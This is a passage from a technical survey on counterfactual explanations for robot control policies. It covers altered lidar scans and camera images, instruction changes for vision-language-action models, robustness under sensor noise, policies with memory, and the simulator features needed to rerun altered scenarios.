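*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four ways of collecting alternative robot behaviour for reward learning rather than explanation. A reward model is a network that scores a robot's progress from observations, and it needs examples of failure as well as success. The paper calls these failures counterfactuals because they show how a task could have gone wrong. It ranks the four sources by the time each example takes, but does not report measured times. The table lists them from slowest to fastest.

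| Source | Work for each example | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | Guide the arm through a failure, put the objects back, replay the motion, label it | Largest gain with five examples per task |
| Running a policy | Run the robot and label the result, at about half the collection cost of guiding | Ten per task matched five guided examples, but twenty did worse than none |
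| Filming a person | Act out a failure without a robot and label it | Second-best at ranking runs with five per task, and little change with more |
| Simulating failures | Almost none, after building the scene once | Best at ten per task, but worse than none at 25–30 |

More examples also meant longer training, so the harm from large amounts may come from the longer training rather than the data. The team then used the reward models to improve an existing robot policy by reinforcement learning on three tasks. The policy succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original reward model, and in 60% to 73% with models trained on the extra failures, depending on where those failures came from.

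Guiding the arm by hand gave the highest average, and the team concluded that the sources that take less effort are competitive with it. That ranking is somewhat uncertain because each average comes from 60 trials, and reliably distinguishing 60% from 73% takes about 195 per condition. The evidence that extra failures help is therefore stronger than the evidence about which source helps most.

Human video is cheap, and a film of a hand dropping a cup can teach a reward model what a dropped cup looks like, but it cannot explain whether a particular robot would have held on. Simulated failures can answer that question only to the extent that the simulator models the grip correctly. Replaying a guided motion on the arm can test whether different movements would have succeeded, and running the policy in an altered scene can test whether the scene made the difference, but these are the two most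 expensive sources in the table.

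## How are counterfactuals built from a real robot's camera and lidar data?

A trial on a physical robot takes minutes, but the robot's log may already hold thousands of real sensor readings. One can alter a recorded reading and query the policy with the result, without rearranging the scene or starting the motors.

Such a query tests only the decision, not whether a real change to the scene would produce the altered reading or whether the robot would stick to its decision a moment later. Altering a laser scan or camera image plausibly is hard because one object affects many values at once. A simulator can redraw the scene after an object moves, but with a recording somebody has to work out what the sensor would have reported.

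### Adding virtual obstacles to a lidar scan

A 2D lidar sweeps a laser around a horizontal circle and measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) worked with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with this kind of sensor. They used reinforcement learning to train its policy, a neural network, in randomly generated simulated rooms. The network receives 180 distances, one for every 2°, plus the direction and distance to the goal. It outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, each a fraction of its maximum, from −1 to 1. Because the network has no memory, a search for counterfactuals only has to change the current input.

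A search that changes the 180 distances independently ignores that neighbouring beams often hit the same surface. Remman and Lekkas showed this problem with DiCE, a general-purpose package for generating counterfactuals. Their test scan had walls to the left and right and the goal straight ahead. The policy drove forward at 96% of full speed while turning slightly left, and they asked what would make it reverse. DiCE returned a jumble of distances that did not resemble a room, even when they put more weight on staying close to the original scan. They concede that the comparison may favour their own method, which they designed for lidar.

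Their method searches for obstacles instead of distances. Six numbers describe each obstacle: one chooses between a circle and a rectangle, three give its position and orientation, and two give its size. With five obstacles, the search has 30 numbers to choose instead of 180. It tests each candidate arrangement in four steps:

1. Place the shapes on a floor plan around the sensor, and reject the arrangement if any shape comes too close to the sensor.
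2. Trace each of the 180 beams to the first virtual surface it meets, which gives a list of virtual distances c.
3. Combine c with the recorded distances b to get the altered scan d.
4. Give d to the policy and score the commands it returns.

There are two ways to do step 3. The first keeps whichever surface is nearer:

dᵢ = min(bᵢ, cᵢ)

The first rule gives the distances the lidar would measure if someone put the virtual obstacles in the room and changed nothing else. The second rule uses the virtual distance wherever a beam meets a virtual obstacle within the sensor's range, and the recorded distance elsewhere. Suppose a real box is 1.0 m away and a virtual one is 1.5 m away in the same direction. The first rule gives 1.0 m, because the real box hides the virtual one. The second gives 1.5 m, as if part of the real box had vanished. The second rule allows larger changes, but someone recreating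 the scene may have to remove objects as well as add them.

The score penalises commands outside the range that the user asked for, and changes to the scan:

score = −λ_y × (distance of the commands from the requested range) − λ_p × (average change per beam)

If the user asks for a forward speed between −1 and 0 and the policy returns 0.3, the first distance is 0.3. For any speed within the range, this distance is 0.

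A genetic algorithm then improves the arrangements, much as the evolutionary versions of RACCER improve sequences of actions. It keeps 100 arrangements at a time for up to 100 generations, so one search queries the policy up to about 10,000 times. It stops early if the best score reaches zero or fails to improve for ten generations.

The tracing step makes the virtual part of the scan geometrically consistent, so the result is far more plausible than DiCE's. The scan still differs from a real one because the virtual distances contain no measurement error. A flat scan also doesn't record an obstacle's height or material.

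### From virtual obstacles to cardboard boxes

Remman and Lekkas used scans from the physical robot in two of their three cases. The third case and the comparison with DiCE used synthetic scans.

| | Starting scan | Requested change | Obstacles in the counterfactuals | Test on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with DiCE | Synthetic, walls on both sides | Reverse | A realistic layout, where DiCE gave noise | None |
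| Case 1 | Real, no obstacles | Reverse | Directly in front | It began by reversing |
| Case 2 | Real, large box in front | Drive forward | More obstacles in front | It drove forward, then went round the boxes |
| Case 3 | Synthetic, box 2.5 m ahead | Turn right instead of left | On the left, in all 100 | None |

In the first case, the goal was straight ahead across an open floor. The team generated ten counterfactuals for reversing, and the four they show all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. If an obstacle behind the robot had been enough to make it reverse, this would have pointed to a fault in the policy. They then put a cardboard box on the floor, similar to an obstacle in one of the counterfactuals, and the robot began by reversing, as the explanation predicted. Its turning commands were erratic, which they attribute to differences between the real room and the simulator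 used for training.

In the second case, the team tried to use a counterfactual to make the robot crash. When a large box was in front of the robot, the policy reversed to the left, and the search looked for obstacles that would make it drive forward instead. The search couldn't remove the box, which would be the obvious answer, because all three cases used the nearer-surface rule, which can only add obstacles. One counterfactual put more obstacles in front of the robot, which makes little sense as a reason to drive forward. The team placed a small box slightly to the right of the large one, and the robot drove forward at first. It then moved forwards and backwards a little, turned right and went round both boxes.

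The explanation was therefore correct about the decision but useless for predicting the outcome, because the robot's first movement gave it a new scan, which the policy used to choose the next command. Remman and Lekkas describe this as a general limitation of counterfactuals for sequential decisions, because an action at one step may not predict what follows.

The team set λ_p to zero, so neither case looked for the smallest change. The search could stop at the first arrangement that produced the requested command, with no penalty for including obstacles that made no difference. The cardboard boxes were also only similar to the virtual obstacles, so the robot's new scan differed from the altered scan used to test the policy. The agreement in the first case is more impressive because it held despite some inaccuracy, but the paper shows only one run for each of the two counterfactuals.

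In the third case, the team investigated the robot's tendency to turn left. In a synthetic scan with a box 2.5 m ahead, the policy drove forward at 96% of full speed and turned left at 96% of its maximum rate. The team generated 100 counterfactuals in which the policy would turn right, allowing one added obstacle in each and setting λ_p to 0.1. All 100 had the obstacle on the left, and the same happened with λ_p set to zero. They conclude that the policy turns left by default here and turns right only if something blocks the way.

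That conclusion fits the result, but the search could only add an obstacle. The policy also takes the direction of the goal as an input, so moving the goal to the right might have changed the turn too. All 100 counterfactuals start from the same scan, so they do not show how the policy behaves in other rooms, and nobody tested any of them on the physical robot.

### A cube that completed a path

Camera images can't be produced by tracing beams across a floor plan. In *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020) instead trained a network to alter the image, as the methods for game frames do. They tested it on a PR2, a large research robot with two arms. The left arm had to travel over a row of objects to a red cube at the end, but it stopped and failed if it reached a gap between objects that was wider than a set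 threshold.

Programmers wrote the controller by hand using standard image-processing techniques such as edge detection, without reinforcement learning or any other machine learning. The team could not train a generator through this code because the code does not provide a way to calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result, so they trained a neural network to imitate the controller. The network takes the camera image and predicts how far the arm's last reachable position will be from the next object, or zero if the arm will reach the target.

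The generator takes an image x of a failure and returns an altered image x′. Its training minimises three quantities:

0.8 × (difference between x and x′) + 0.1 × (realism loss) + 0.1 × (predicted distance left to cover)

The realism loss comes from a critic, which serves the same role as the discriminator in a GAN. The model that imitates the controller stays fixed during this training. A final network removes some of the noise from the generated image.

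In the main example, the gap between a blue cube and the red target was too wide, and the generator drew a green cube between them. A person placed a real cube there, the original controller ran again, and the arm reached the target. In another scene, the generator filled the gap with two objects. Smith and Ramamoorthy report that the controller succeeded in these scenes too, but do not give the number of trials.

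Moving the red cube closer would also have solved the problem. The generator may have added a cube instead because that changes the image in one place, while moving a cube changes it in two. But moving the red cube might well be less work for the person clearing the table than finding another one.

Unlike the lidar search, this method looked for a change of outcome from the start, and the physical run confirmed the change. The run also removed any doubt about the imitation network, since the original controller ran the arm. But the outcome was easy to predict, because the arm's success depended almost entirely on the controller's rule about gaps and hardly at all on friction, weight or grip. A cube in the right place would always satisfy that rule.

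### Using the size of the change to compare controllers

Smith and Ramamoorthy also used counterfactuals to measure the robustness of three controllers they trained for a Husky, a wheeled vehicle, on a simulated oil platform. The controllers learned from a human operator's driving, not from rewards. Each takes an overhead image and predicts the vehicle's position at five moments over the next five seconds. The first controller had seen cones and barriers during training, the second only cones, and the third no obstacles.

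The usual test of robustness is to add increasing random noise to the image until the prediction shifts by a set amount. By this test, the three controllers were about equally robust. The team then took ten scenes and searched for altered versions in which each controller would predict a path in various desired directions. The first controller needed the smallest changes. The second did about as well in most scenes but worse in the two that contained a barrier. The third did badly in every scene except one without obstacles.

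Random noise had not revealed this difference because it does not resemble anything the controllers learned to react to. The third controller's high score needs careful interpretation because it combines large changes with failed ones. That controller had never learned to respond to obstacles, so moving them had little effect on its prediction, and the search often failed to reach the desired path.

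Smith and Ramamoorthy count a small counterfactual as a good sign, because it means that a slight rearrangement gets a stuck vehicle moving again. Remman and Lekkas instead prefer a large one, because they consider a controller robust if only a large change affects it. A small change is therefore better when it rescues a failing robot, but not when it makes a working one fail.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

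Image generators have improved enough since 2020 that researchers no longer have to train one for each robot. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited photographs from a robot's cameras using Imagen 3, a general image model that follows written instructions. Their system, RoboART, predicts how often a policy will succeed after a change to the scene, such as blue lighting or a person standing by the table. The user proposes the changes, so RoboART does not search for the smallest one.

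They tested two policies that control a KUKA arm and pick up objects from a table. Both learned by imitating more than 3,000 demonstrations, which a motion planner produced, and neither used reinforcement learning. For each change, RoboART works as follows:

1. Take photographs from the start of recorded episodes and have Imagen 3 make four edited versions of each.
2. Have a vision-language model pick the best version, or discard the photograph if none of the four shows the requested change.
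3. Feed the edited photographs to the policy and record its internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers.
4. Measure how far each representation is from the most similar ones in the training data, and flag the photograph as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold.
5. Predict a success rate of 1 minus the share of photographs flagged.

Both policies succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions, so RoboART sets the threshold to flag about 35% of unedited photographs. If it flags 80 out of 100 photographs edited to have blue lighting, it predicts a success rate of 20%. This assumes that a policy fails more often when its input is unfamiliar. RoboART never compares the policy's actions on the edited and unedited photographs.

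The team checked the predictions for twelve changes: three colours of lighting, three colours of table, four added objects, a person and a different table height. They ran each policy at least 20 times per change, more than 500 trials in total. The predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The correlations between the predicted and real rankings of the changes were 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of the error comes from the measurements, because a success rate near 50% measured over 20 trials is typically off by about 11 points.

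Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person near the table had almost no effect. RoboART ranked the two changes correctly, though many people would have guessed the reverse because the training data included many object positions. The team then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. Retraining on these data raised the success rate in those conditions to between two and seven times its previous level.

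Majumdar and colleagues list several differences between edited and real scenes. Edits to the lighting change the colours but not the shadows. Imagen 3 edits the images from the arm's overhead and wrist cameras separately, so an added object can have a different shape in each. To represent a different table height, they enlarged the part of the image that shows the table instead of having the model redraw it.

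When the team used real photographs of the altered scenes instead of edited ones, the average errors were 20 and 21 points, no better than before. The comparison is rough because they had only about 20 real photographs per change, compared with 100 edited ones. Still, it suggests that much of the error comes from treating unfamiliar input as a sign of failure, which better image editing would not fix.

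Better editing cannot help with changes that are invisible to the camera, such as sand inside a toy can, so Majumdar and colleagues suggest simulation for these cases. Physical simulation can also find failures that depend on contact. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search for small changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail, first in simulation and then in tests on real hardware.

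Comparing the policy's actions on the original and altered images is a more direct test of its decision. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, did this in simulation with two policies that had learned from demonstrations. They rendered the same moment of a task twice, once normally and once with a change that should not matter, such as a different tablecloth, and measured how far the predicted action moved:

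drift = average of ‖N(a′) − N(a)‖

Here a and a′ are the actions for the normal and altered images, and N rescales each part of the action so that different units are comparable. High drift is a warning sign because the correct action is the same for both images. The policies succeeded in 96% and 90% of normal runs, but only in 30% and 32% on average under 22 such changes, and changes with more drift tended to cause more failures. The measure requires pairs of images that differ only in the intended change. A simulator can produce such pairs exactly, while an image editor may also make unintended changes.

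### Changing the instruction instead of the scene

Many recent robots run vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. These models learn mostly from human demonstrations. The instruction is their easiest input to alter, because replacing "left" with "right" requires no image editing and produces a sentence a user could have written.

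Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, kept the scene the same and asked for a different task that was also possible in it. They set out three identical white cups for a real Franka arm running the π0.5 model, which they had trained with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one for each of the others. The robot took the middle cup in eight of ten trials when asked for the left one, and in seven of ten when asked for the right one. Changing "middle" to "left" was therefore mostly a semifactual, since the robot usually did the same thing anyway. The model did much better with drinks cans, and went for the correct one in 19 of 20 trials when asked for Sprite or Fanta instead of Coke.

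A robot might take the wrong cup because it ignores the instruction or because it never learned the other movement. Fang and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation in simulation. Without any instruction, π0.5 still completed 52% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 97% when it had one, so it could often choose the right action from the scene alone. When they removed the object that the models had learned to pick up in a scene, the average success rate of three models on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. Practice also matters, since on the real arm a second demonstration of putting a cup in a basket raised successes from two in ten to eight in ten.

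The team also used the comparison to correct the robot while it was running. At each step, they computed one action with the instruction and another from the images alone, and exaggerated the difference:

a = a_images + ω (a_instruction − a_images)

If the arm would move straight ahead based on the images alone and the instruction shifts the movement 2 cm to the left, then setting ω to 1.5, as was done for π0.5, makes the shift 3 cm. In the trials with the left and right cups, this reduced the number of times the robot took the middle cup from 15 to 12 out of 20. The formula can only amplify an effect the instruction already has, so it does little when the actions with and without the instruction are almost the same.

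An instruction can affect a robot's actions without the robot following it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports simulated tests that replaced a noun, or the whole instruction, with something unrelated. Replacing the instruction changed the models' intermediate action predictions and often lowered their success at the original task. The models were clearly sensitive to the words, but this doesn't show that they followed them, because a model that treats unfamiliar words as noise would also do worse.

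In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the two possibilities by testing advice about how to do a task. They collected failed runs of five models in simulation and had a vision-language model watch each failure and write a correction, such as where to grip the object. In a check of 50 corrections, 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then repeated each run from the same starting state and random seed, adding either the correction or the opposite advice. For comparison, they also retried with the original instruction and a new seed.

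| Share of failed runs that then succeeded | Correction | Opposite advice | Plain retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models (390 failures) | 12.8% | 11.8% | 28.2% |
| Two models built to follow instructions better (294 failures) | 6.8% | 3.4% | 11.2% |

The difference between good and opposite advice was not statistically significant for any of the five models. The plain retry did best, but it had an advantage because the runs with advice reused the random seed that had already led to failure. Comparing the two kinds of advice is fairer, since only the advice differed.

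Park and colleagues suspected that the models had never learned to use such advice, because their training data give the same instruction throughout an episode. They retrained the models with descriptions of each stage of the movement. The robot then moved in the advised direction in about 84% of evaluated runs, up from 53%, which was close to the 50% expected by chance. However, the success rate did not consistently rise, and moving in the advised direction was often not enough to complete the task.

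## What happens to a counterfactual when the sensors are noisy?

A counterfactual search looks for the nearest input that changes the policy's action, so it stops just past the decision boundary, which separates inputs that lead to different actions. Querying the policy confirms the new action only for that exact input. When somebody recreates the altered scene in front of a physical robot, the sensor returns a slightly different input each time. This close to the boundary, almost half of all small errors push the input back to the original side, and the robot takes its original action.

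### The 0.50 m threshold with a noisy sensor

The corridor robot stops when its sensor reads under 0.50 m. Suppose the readings scatter around the true distance in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation σ of 0.03 m, so that about two-thirds of them are within 3 cm of the truth. If the obstacle is at distance d, the probability that a reading triggers a stop is

P(stop) = Φ((0.50 − d) / σ)

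where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At 0.49 m, the counterfactual for an exact sensor, the robot stops on only about 63% of readings. For 95%, the obstacle has to be 1.645 standard deviations inside the threshold, at 0.50 − 1.645 × 0.03 ≈ 0.45 m. The explanation should therefore give a change of 0.15 m, not 0.11 m.

Noise of this size is realistic. ROBOTIS, which makes the TurtleBot3, specifies one of the robot's lidars as accurate to ±5% and precise to ±3.5% between 0.5 and 3.5 m. At 0.60 m, those are errors of about 0.03 m and 0.02 m. The specified errors are smaller below 0.5 m, so a constant 0.03 m is somewhat pessimistic there.

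The original distance usually comes from the same sensor. If we have only a single reading of 0.60 m, the true distance is uncertain too, and the errors in the original and new readings combine to √2 × 0.03 = 0.042 m. Moving the obstacle 0.15 m closer triggers a stop on about 88% of readings, and it must move 0.17 m closer to reach 95%. An explanation that gives the obstacle's new position, 0.45 m from the robot, instead of how far to move it avoids the error from the original reading.

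A policy that acts on the average of several readings is less affected by noise. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the standard deviation to 0.03/√9 = 0.01 m and moves the 95% point to about 0.48 m. But readings are often correlated, and if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the average still has a standard deviation of 0.022 m. If every reading is 2 cm too long, an obstacle at 0.48 m gives an average of about 0.50 m, and the robot stops only half the time, however many readings it takes.

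Averaging also takes time. The ROBOTIS lidar makes five scans a second, so nine scans take 1.8 seconds. In that time, a robot moving at 0.30 m/s towards an obstacle 0.60 m away would cover 0.54 m and end up 0.06 m from it. Unless its software corrects for the motion, the average would mix readings taken at different distances.

### Requiring a probability

The general remedy is to replace "the action changes" with "the action changes with probability at least p":

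minimise d(x, x′) subject to P[π(o) = a′ | x′] ≥ p

Here x′ is the altered state, and o is an observation that the sensors might return in that state. With exact sensors, o always equals x′ and the condition reduces to ordinary validity. For a single threshold and Gaussian noise, the answer is simple:

smallest change = distance to the boundary + σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to p, such as 1.645 for 95%. The table applies this formula to an obstacle that is really at 0.60 m.

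| Required probability of a stop | Change with σ = 0.03 m | Change with σ = 0.01 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.100 m | 0.100 m |
| 80% | 0.125 m | 0.108 m |
| 95% | 0.149 m | 0.116 m |
| 99% | 0.170 m | 0.123 m |
| 99.9% | 0.193 m | 0.131 m |

A more robust counterfactual is therefore farther from the original input, and the last few percentage points of robustness add the most distance. The choice of p depends on how the explanation will be used. A developer looking for the threshold might accept 80%, while a person deciding how close to stand to the robot would want a much higher value.

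Some questions have no answer when p is high. Suppose the robot slows down when the reading is between 0.40 and 0.50 m and stops only below 0.40 m, and somebody asks what would have made it slow down. The most reliable position is the middle of the band, at 0.45 m, but with noise of 0.03 m about 10% of readings there still fall outside the band. No position reaches 95%, and the system generating the explanation should report this instead of offering the position that comes closest.

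If the policy is a neural network, one can estimate the probability by adding random noise to the altered input many times and counting the policy's responses. A thousand noisy copies are enough to estimate a 95% rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. This doesn't require a robot, but it multiplies the number of queries by a thousand. It therefore makes sense to use a few copies during the search and many for the final candidates.

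### Methods built for loan applicants

Research on robust counterfactuals for classifiers includes methods for people who follow advice inexactly. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, give the example of somebody who needs a raise of $500 and gets $505 or $499.95. They define the invalidation rate as the probability that a counterfactual stops working when small random errors affect it. If f is the classifier's score, positive for approval and negative for rejection, the rate for Gaussian errors is approximately

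1 − Φ(f(x′) / (σ ‖∇f(x′)‖))

The gradient ∇f measures how steeply the score changes around x′. On the boundary, f is 0 and the rate is 50%. Their method, PROBE, adds a penalty to the search of Wachter and colleagues whenever this rate exceeds a user-set limit. It moves x′ until the decision has changed and the rate is within that limit. The formula treats the classifier as linear near x′. A version based on random samples handles other kinds of noise.

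The team tested PROBE on three data sets about people, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the average invalidation rate for neural networks, followed in brackets by the average size of the change, summed over all features.

| | Income | Reoffending | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 50% (0.30) | 46% (0.20) | 43% (0.26) |
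| PROBE, with a limit of 35% | 35% (1.43) | 33% (0.80) | 25% (0.47) |
| ROAR, a worst-case method | 0% (19.8) | 1% (6.41) | worked for only 6% of people |

The ordinary counterfactuals fail about as often as expected at a boundary. PROBE's fail less often but require larger changes, especially on the income data, where the change became almost five times larger and the failure rate fell by only 15 percentage points. The noise there was large compared with the original change, much more so than for the corridor robot. On the two data sets where ROAR usually found a counterfactual, its counterfactuals failed far less often than PROBE's, although Pawelczyk and colleagues describe PROBE as more robust than the worst-case methods and as requiring smaller changes. ROAR's designers built it to withstand changes to the model rather than to the input.

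A worst-case method requires the decision to change for every error up to a certain size. For the corridor robot with errors of up to 5 cm, that means placing the obstacle just inside 0.45 m. For a camera image, though, "every error" includes patterns designed to fool the network, which ordinary sensor noise is very unlikely to produce. Requiring the decision to change with at least a certain probability seems better suited to sensors, provided somebody has measured the noise.

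Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) surveyed 35 methods in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*. Of these, 18 deal with changes to the model and nine with inexact execution of the suggested change. They found no user studies. All their definitions assume a classifier, but the mathematics also applies to a policy with a few discrete actions, because noise in carrying out a change and noise in sensing it both add an error to the counterfactual input x′. For motor commands, the requested action again has to be a range.

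Unlike a lender deciding on a loan application, a robot makes a new decision at every sensor reading. With the obstacle at 0.49 m, the corridor robot stops on 63% of readings and keeps driving on the rest, so it moves in jerks. Over three independent readings, the probability that it stops at least once is 95%. "I would have stopped" is therefore ambiguous unless the explanation makes clear whether the robot would have stopped at that reading, at some point in the next second, or for good.

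Errors can also build up when a counterfactual has several steps. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) models this for people who carry out advice in stages. A robot following a route like those RACCER finds has the same problem. After ten moves, each with an independent error of 1 cm, its position is typically off by about 3 cm.

### Policies that remember

So far the policy has used only the latest reading or an average of the last few readings. Many robots use a much longer history, because one observation rarely identifies the state. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard account of such partially observable tasks. The best action depends on the whole history of observations and actions, or equivalently on the belief, which is the probability of each possible state given that history. Exact beliefs take too much computation,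 so the policy usually learns a summary of the history instead.

Memory can make a single altered frame meaningless. Suppose the corridor robot follows a trolley at a steady 0.60 m and updates an estimate of the distance five times a second:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × reading

The robot stops when the estimate falls below 0.50 m. In the long run, this filter reduces independent noise by the same factor as averaging nine readings. If the estimate is 0.60 m and we change only the latest reading, that reading has to be below 0.10 m to trigger a stop. The trolley would have had to move half a metre towards the robot in a fifth of a second.

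Changing several readings gives more sensible counterfactuals. If we ignore noise, the robot stops when the trolley is at 0.49 m for 11 readings (2.2 seconds) or at 0.45 m for five (one second). The first change is smaller in distance and the second in duration, so which counts as smallest depends on how one weighs distance against duration.

Learned estimators can be harder to predict than this filter. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained one for ANYmal, a physical four-legged robot. They first used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a teacher policy with perfect information about the terrain. They then trained a second network to imitate the teacher from noisy height measurements and the robot's sense of its own joints and movement. This second network has a memory and learns how much weight to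 give the height measurements at each moment. A counterfactual that alters those measurements may therefore have little effect when the network gives them little weight.

The noise in its training was also more realistic than independent Gaussian errors. Some errors changed at every time step, either separately for each measured point or together for a whole foot. Others stayed constant for an entire episode, like the 2 cm bias of the corridor sensor. A sampling estimate of a counterfactual's probability should include both kinds.

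### Altering the whole history

The most direct adaptation is to alter a sequence of observations and update the policy's memory with each one. For a range sensor, this means moving a virtual obstacle along a plausible path and computing the scan at each step. For a camera, it means editing a video so that an object keeps its shape and moves smoothly. *Back to the Feature* (2025), which produces counterfactual videos for classifiers, describes this as underexplored and technically difficult.

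A recorded history also stops applying once the altered observations make the robot act differently, because the robot would then have been somewhere else at the next step. With continuous commands, the recording becomes inaccurate from the first altered frame, although the error may stay small for a while. A search that uses only a log can therefore test the first clear change of decision but not what the robot would have done afterwards.

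Several methods alter the agent's past actions instead of its observations. *ACTER* does this to avoid failures, and *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) looks for the best sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) allow a range for each transition probability, because limited data cannot determine it exactly. They then find the fewest action changes that would have achieved the desired expected return under every model consistent with the data. Their method needs a finite set of states and an exact record of the states the agent visited, so it handles uncertainty about how actions change the state but not errors in the sensor readings.

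The closest robotics example is *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025). A behaviour tree is a set of rules, usually written by programmers, that determines which step a robot carries out next, so there is no learned policy to explain. The system stores snapshots of past states and decisions, and its explanations can refer to earlier moments as well as the present one. The team tested it on simulated trees. Remman and Lekkas did use reinforcement learning and a physical robot. They acknowledge that their navigation task would normally benefit from memory, but they left it out for simplicity.

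### Explaining in terms of the estimate

Another option is to alter the robot's estimate instead of its sensor readings. For the robot behind the trolley, the explanation would be "I would have stopped had my estimate been below 0.50 m." This is exact despite the noise because the decision depends on the estimate, but it does not specify where the trolley would have had to be.

Experiments on the ANYmal robot provide evidence that a physical robot's estimates can be made readable. Miki and colleagues trained a decoder that turns the network's internal summary into a map of terrain heights. When they put a soft foam block in front of the robot, the sensors measured a solid step, and the decoded map showed one too until a foot sank into the foam. The estimated height then fell and stayed low after the foot had left the ground. The robot can therefore step differently at two moments with the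 same height measurements. The relevant counterfactual is what the robot would have done if the block had borne its weight, which can't be expressed by editing the current measurements.

Editing ANYmal's decoded map would not change its actions, however, because the policy uses the internal summary rather than the map. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) describes a design that is easier to test. A network with memory builds a height map from the images of one forward-facing depth camera, the body's orientation and the foot positions. The map includes terrain that has passed out of view, and the walking controllers take it as input. One could raise a step in the map by 5 cm and see how the controllers respond, but one would still have to check that some real scene could produce that map. Neither quadruped study searched for counterfactuals.

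The estimate can also be a full belief instead of a single best guess, which matters when someone criticises a decision in hindsight. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, simulated a robot searching a grid for a hidden target, using a planner rather than a learned policy. In one run the robot earned 270 points, and a more direct path would have earned 334. But the robot did not know where the target was when it chose its path, and averaged over every possible location, the direct path was the worse choice. It scored 0.30 on a measure of how often and how soon the robot found the target, compared with 0.73 for the robot's policy.

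### Reporting a range

The simplest adaptation is to report a range of changes instead of a single point. For the corridor robot with single readings and noise of 0.03 m, the explanation could be:

- At 0.45 m or closer, it stops on at least 95% of readings.
- Between 0.45 and 0.55 m, its response is less predictable.
- At 0.55 m or farther, it drives on at least 95% of the time.

Noise also weakens the semifactual "Even if the obstacle had been 0.09 m closer, I would still have driven on", which is true on only about 63% of readings. For it to be true on 95% of readings, the distance has to be reduced from 0.09 m to 0.05 m. Elashkin and Grumberg's robustness regions serve a similar purpose in grid worlds, but they don't model sensor noise.

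Love and colleagues give counterfactuals as ranges. In their memory exercise, the simulated robot ends the task because the user's frustration is 0.8, and it would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been "0.7 or lower". A real robot could only estimate frustration, and the range has no margin for errors in that estimate. For classifiers, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that computes regions of counterfactuals that remain valid under small perturbations. That method would still need testing with a robot's real sensor errors.

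Testing decisions this way is quick because the robot does not have to move. The tester can put a box 0.45 m from the sensor, leave the motors off and feed the real readings to the policy. At five scans a second, 200 readings take 40 seconds. If their errors are independent, that is enough to estimate a 95% rate to within about 3 percentage points. Readings from one placement may share the same bias, so the tester should pick up the box and put it back several times, and try boxes with different surfaces.

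## What must a simulator let you control?

A test with the motors off shows only what the robot decides. Finding out whether it would have avoided a collision requires running the altered situation from the same starting point, which is never exactly possible on a physical robot. A simulator can do this if it supports a few operations.

Suppose the corridor robot braked on a wet floor and hit the obstacle, and somebody asks whether a dry floor would have prevented the collision. The simulator must let them:

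- Set any state. The new run has to start just before the robot brakes, with the same position, speed and motor state as in the original run.
- Change one factor alone. If drying the floor also moves the obstacle or changes the light, the result can't be attributed to the floor.
- Keep the random draws fixed. With new sensor errors and new wheel slip, the robot might stop in time by luck.
- Rerun the same policy. If the policy has a memory, the simulator has to restore that too, along with any random numbers the policy uses to choose actions.
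- Reject impossible scenes. A search will otherwise return an obstacle that is halfway inside a wall.

The operations also have to be automatic, because a search such as RACCER's resets the simulator thousands of times.

Reusing a seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence, isn't enough to keep the random draws fixed. Suppose the simulator draws from a single sequence, using one number for each obstacle's measurement error and then one for wheel slip. If we remove an obstacle, the simulator uses one number fewer, so the wheel slip and every later random event get different numbers. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence prevents this. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as the same slip if the robot reaches a puddle a second later than it did in the original run.

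### What common simulators offer

Several robot simulators can restore a state exactly, but it is easy to leave something out. MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation describes the physics simulator as deterministic and lists functions for reading, setting and copying its state. Both copies continue identically if the user copies everything that feeds into the next step, including positions, velocities, motor commands, applied forces and the accelerations from the previous step, which the solver uses as its first guess. Leaving out these accelerations has a negligible effect on a single step, but in many physical systems tiny differences grow exponentially, and the two runs soon diverge. Someone comparing a wet floor with a dry one could mistake this divergence for an effect of the floor.

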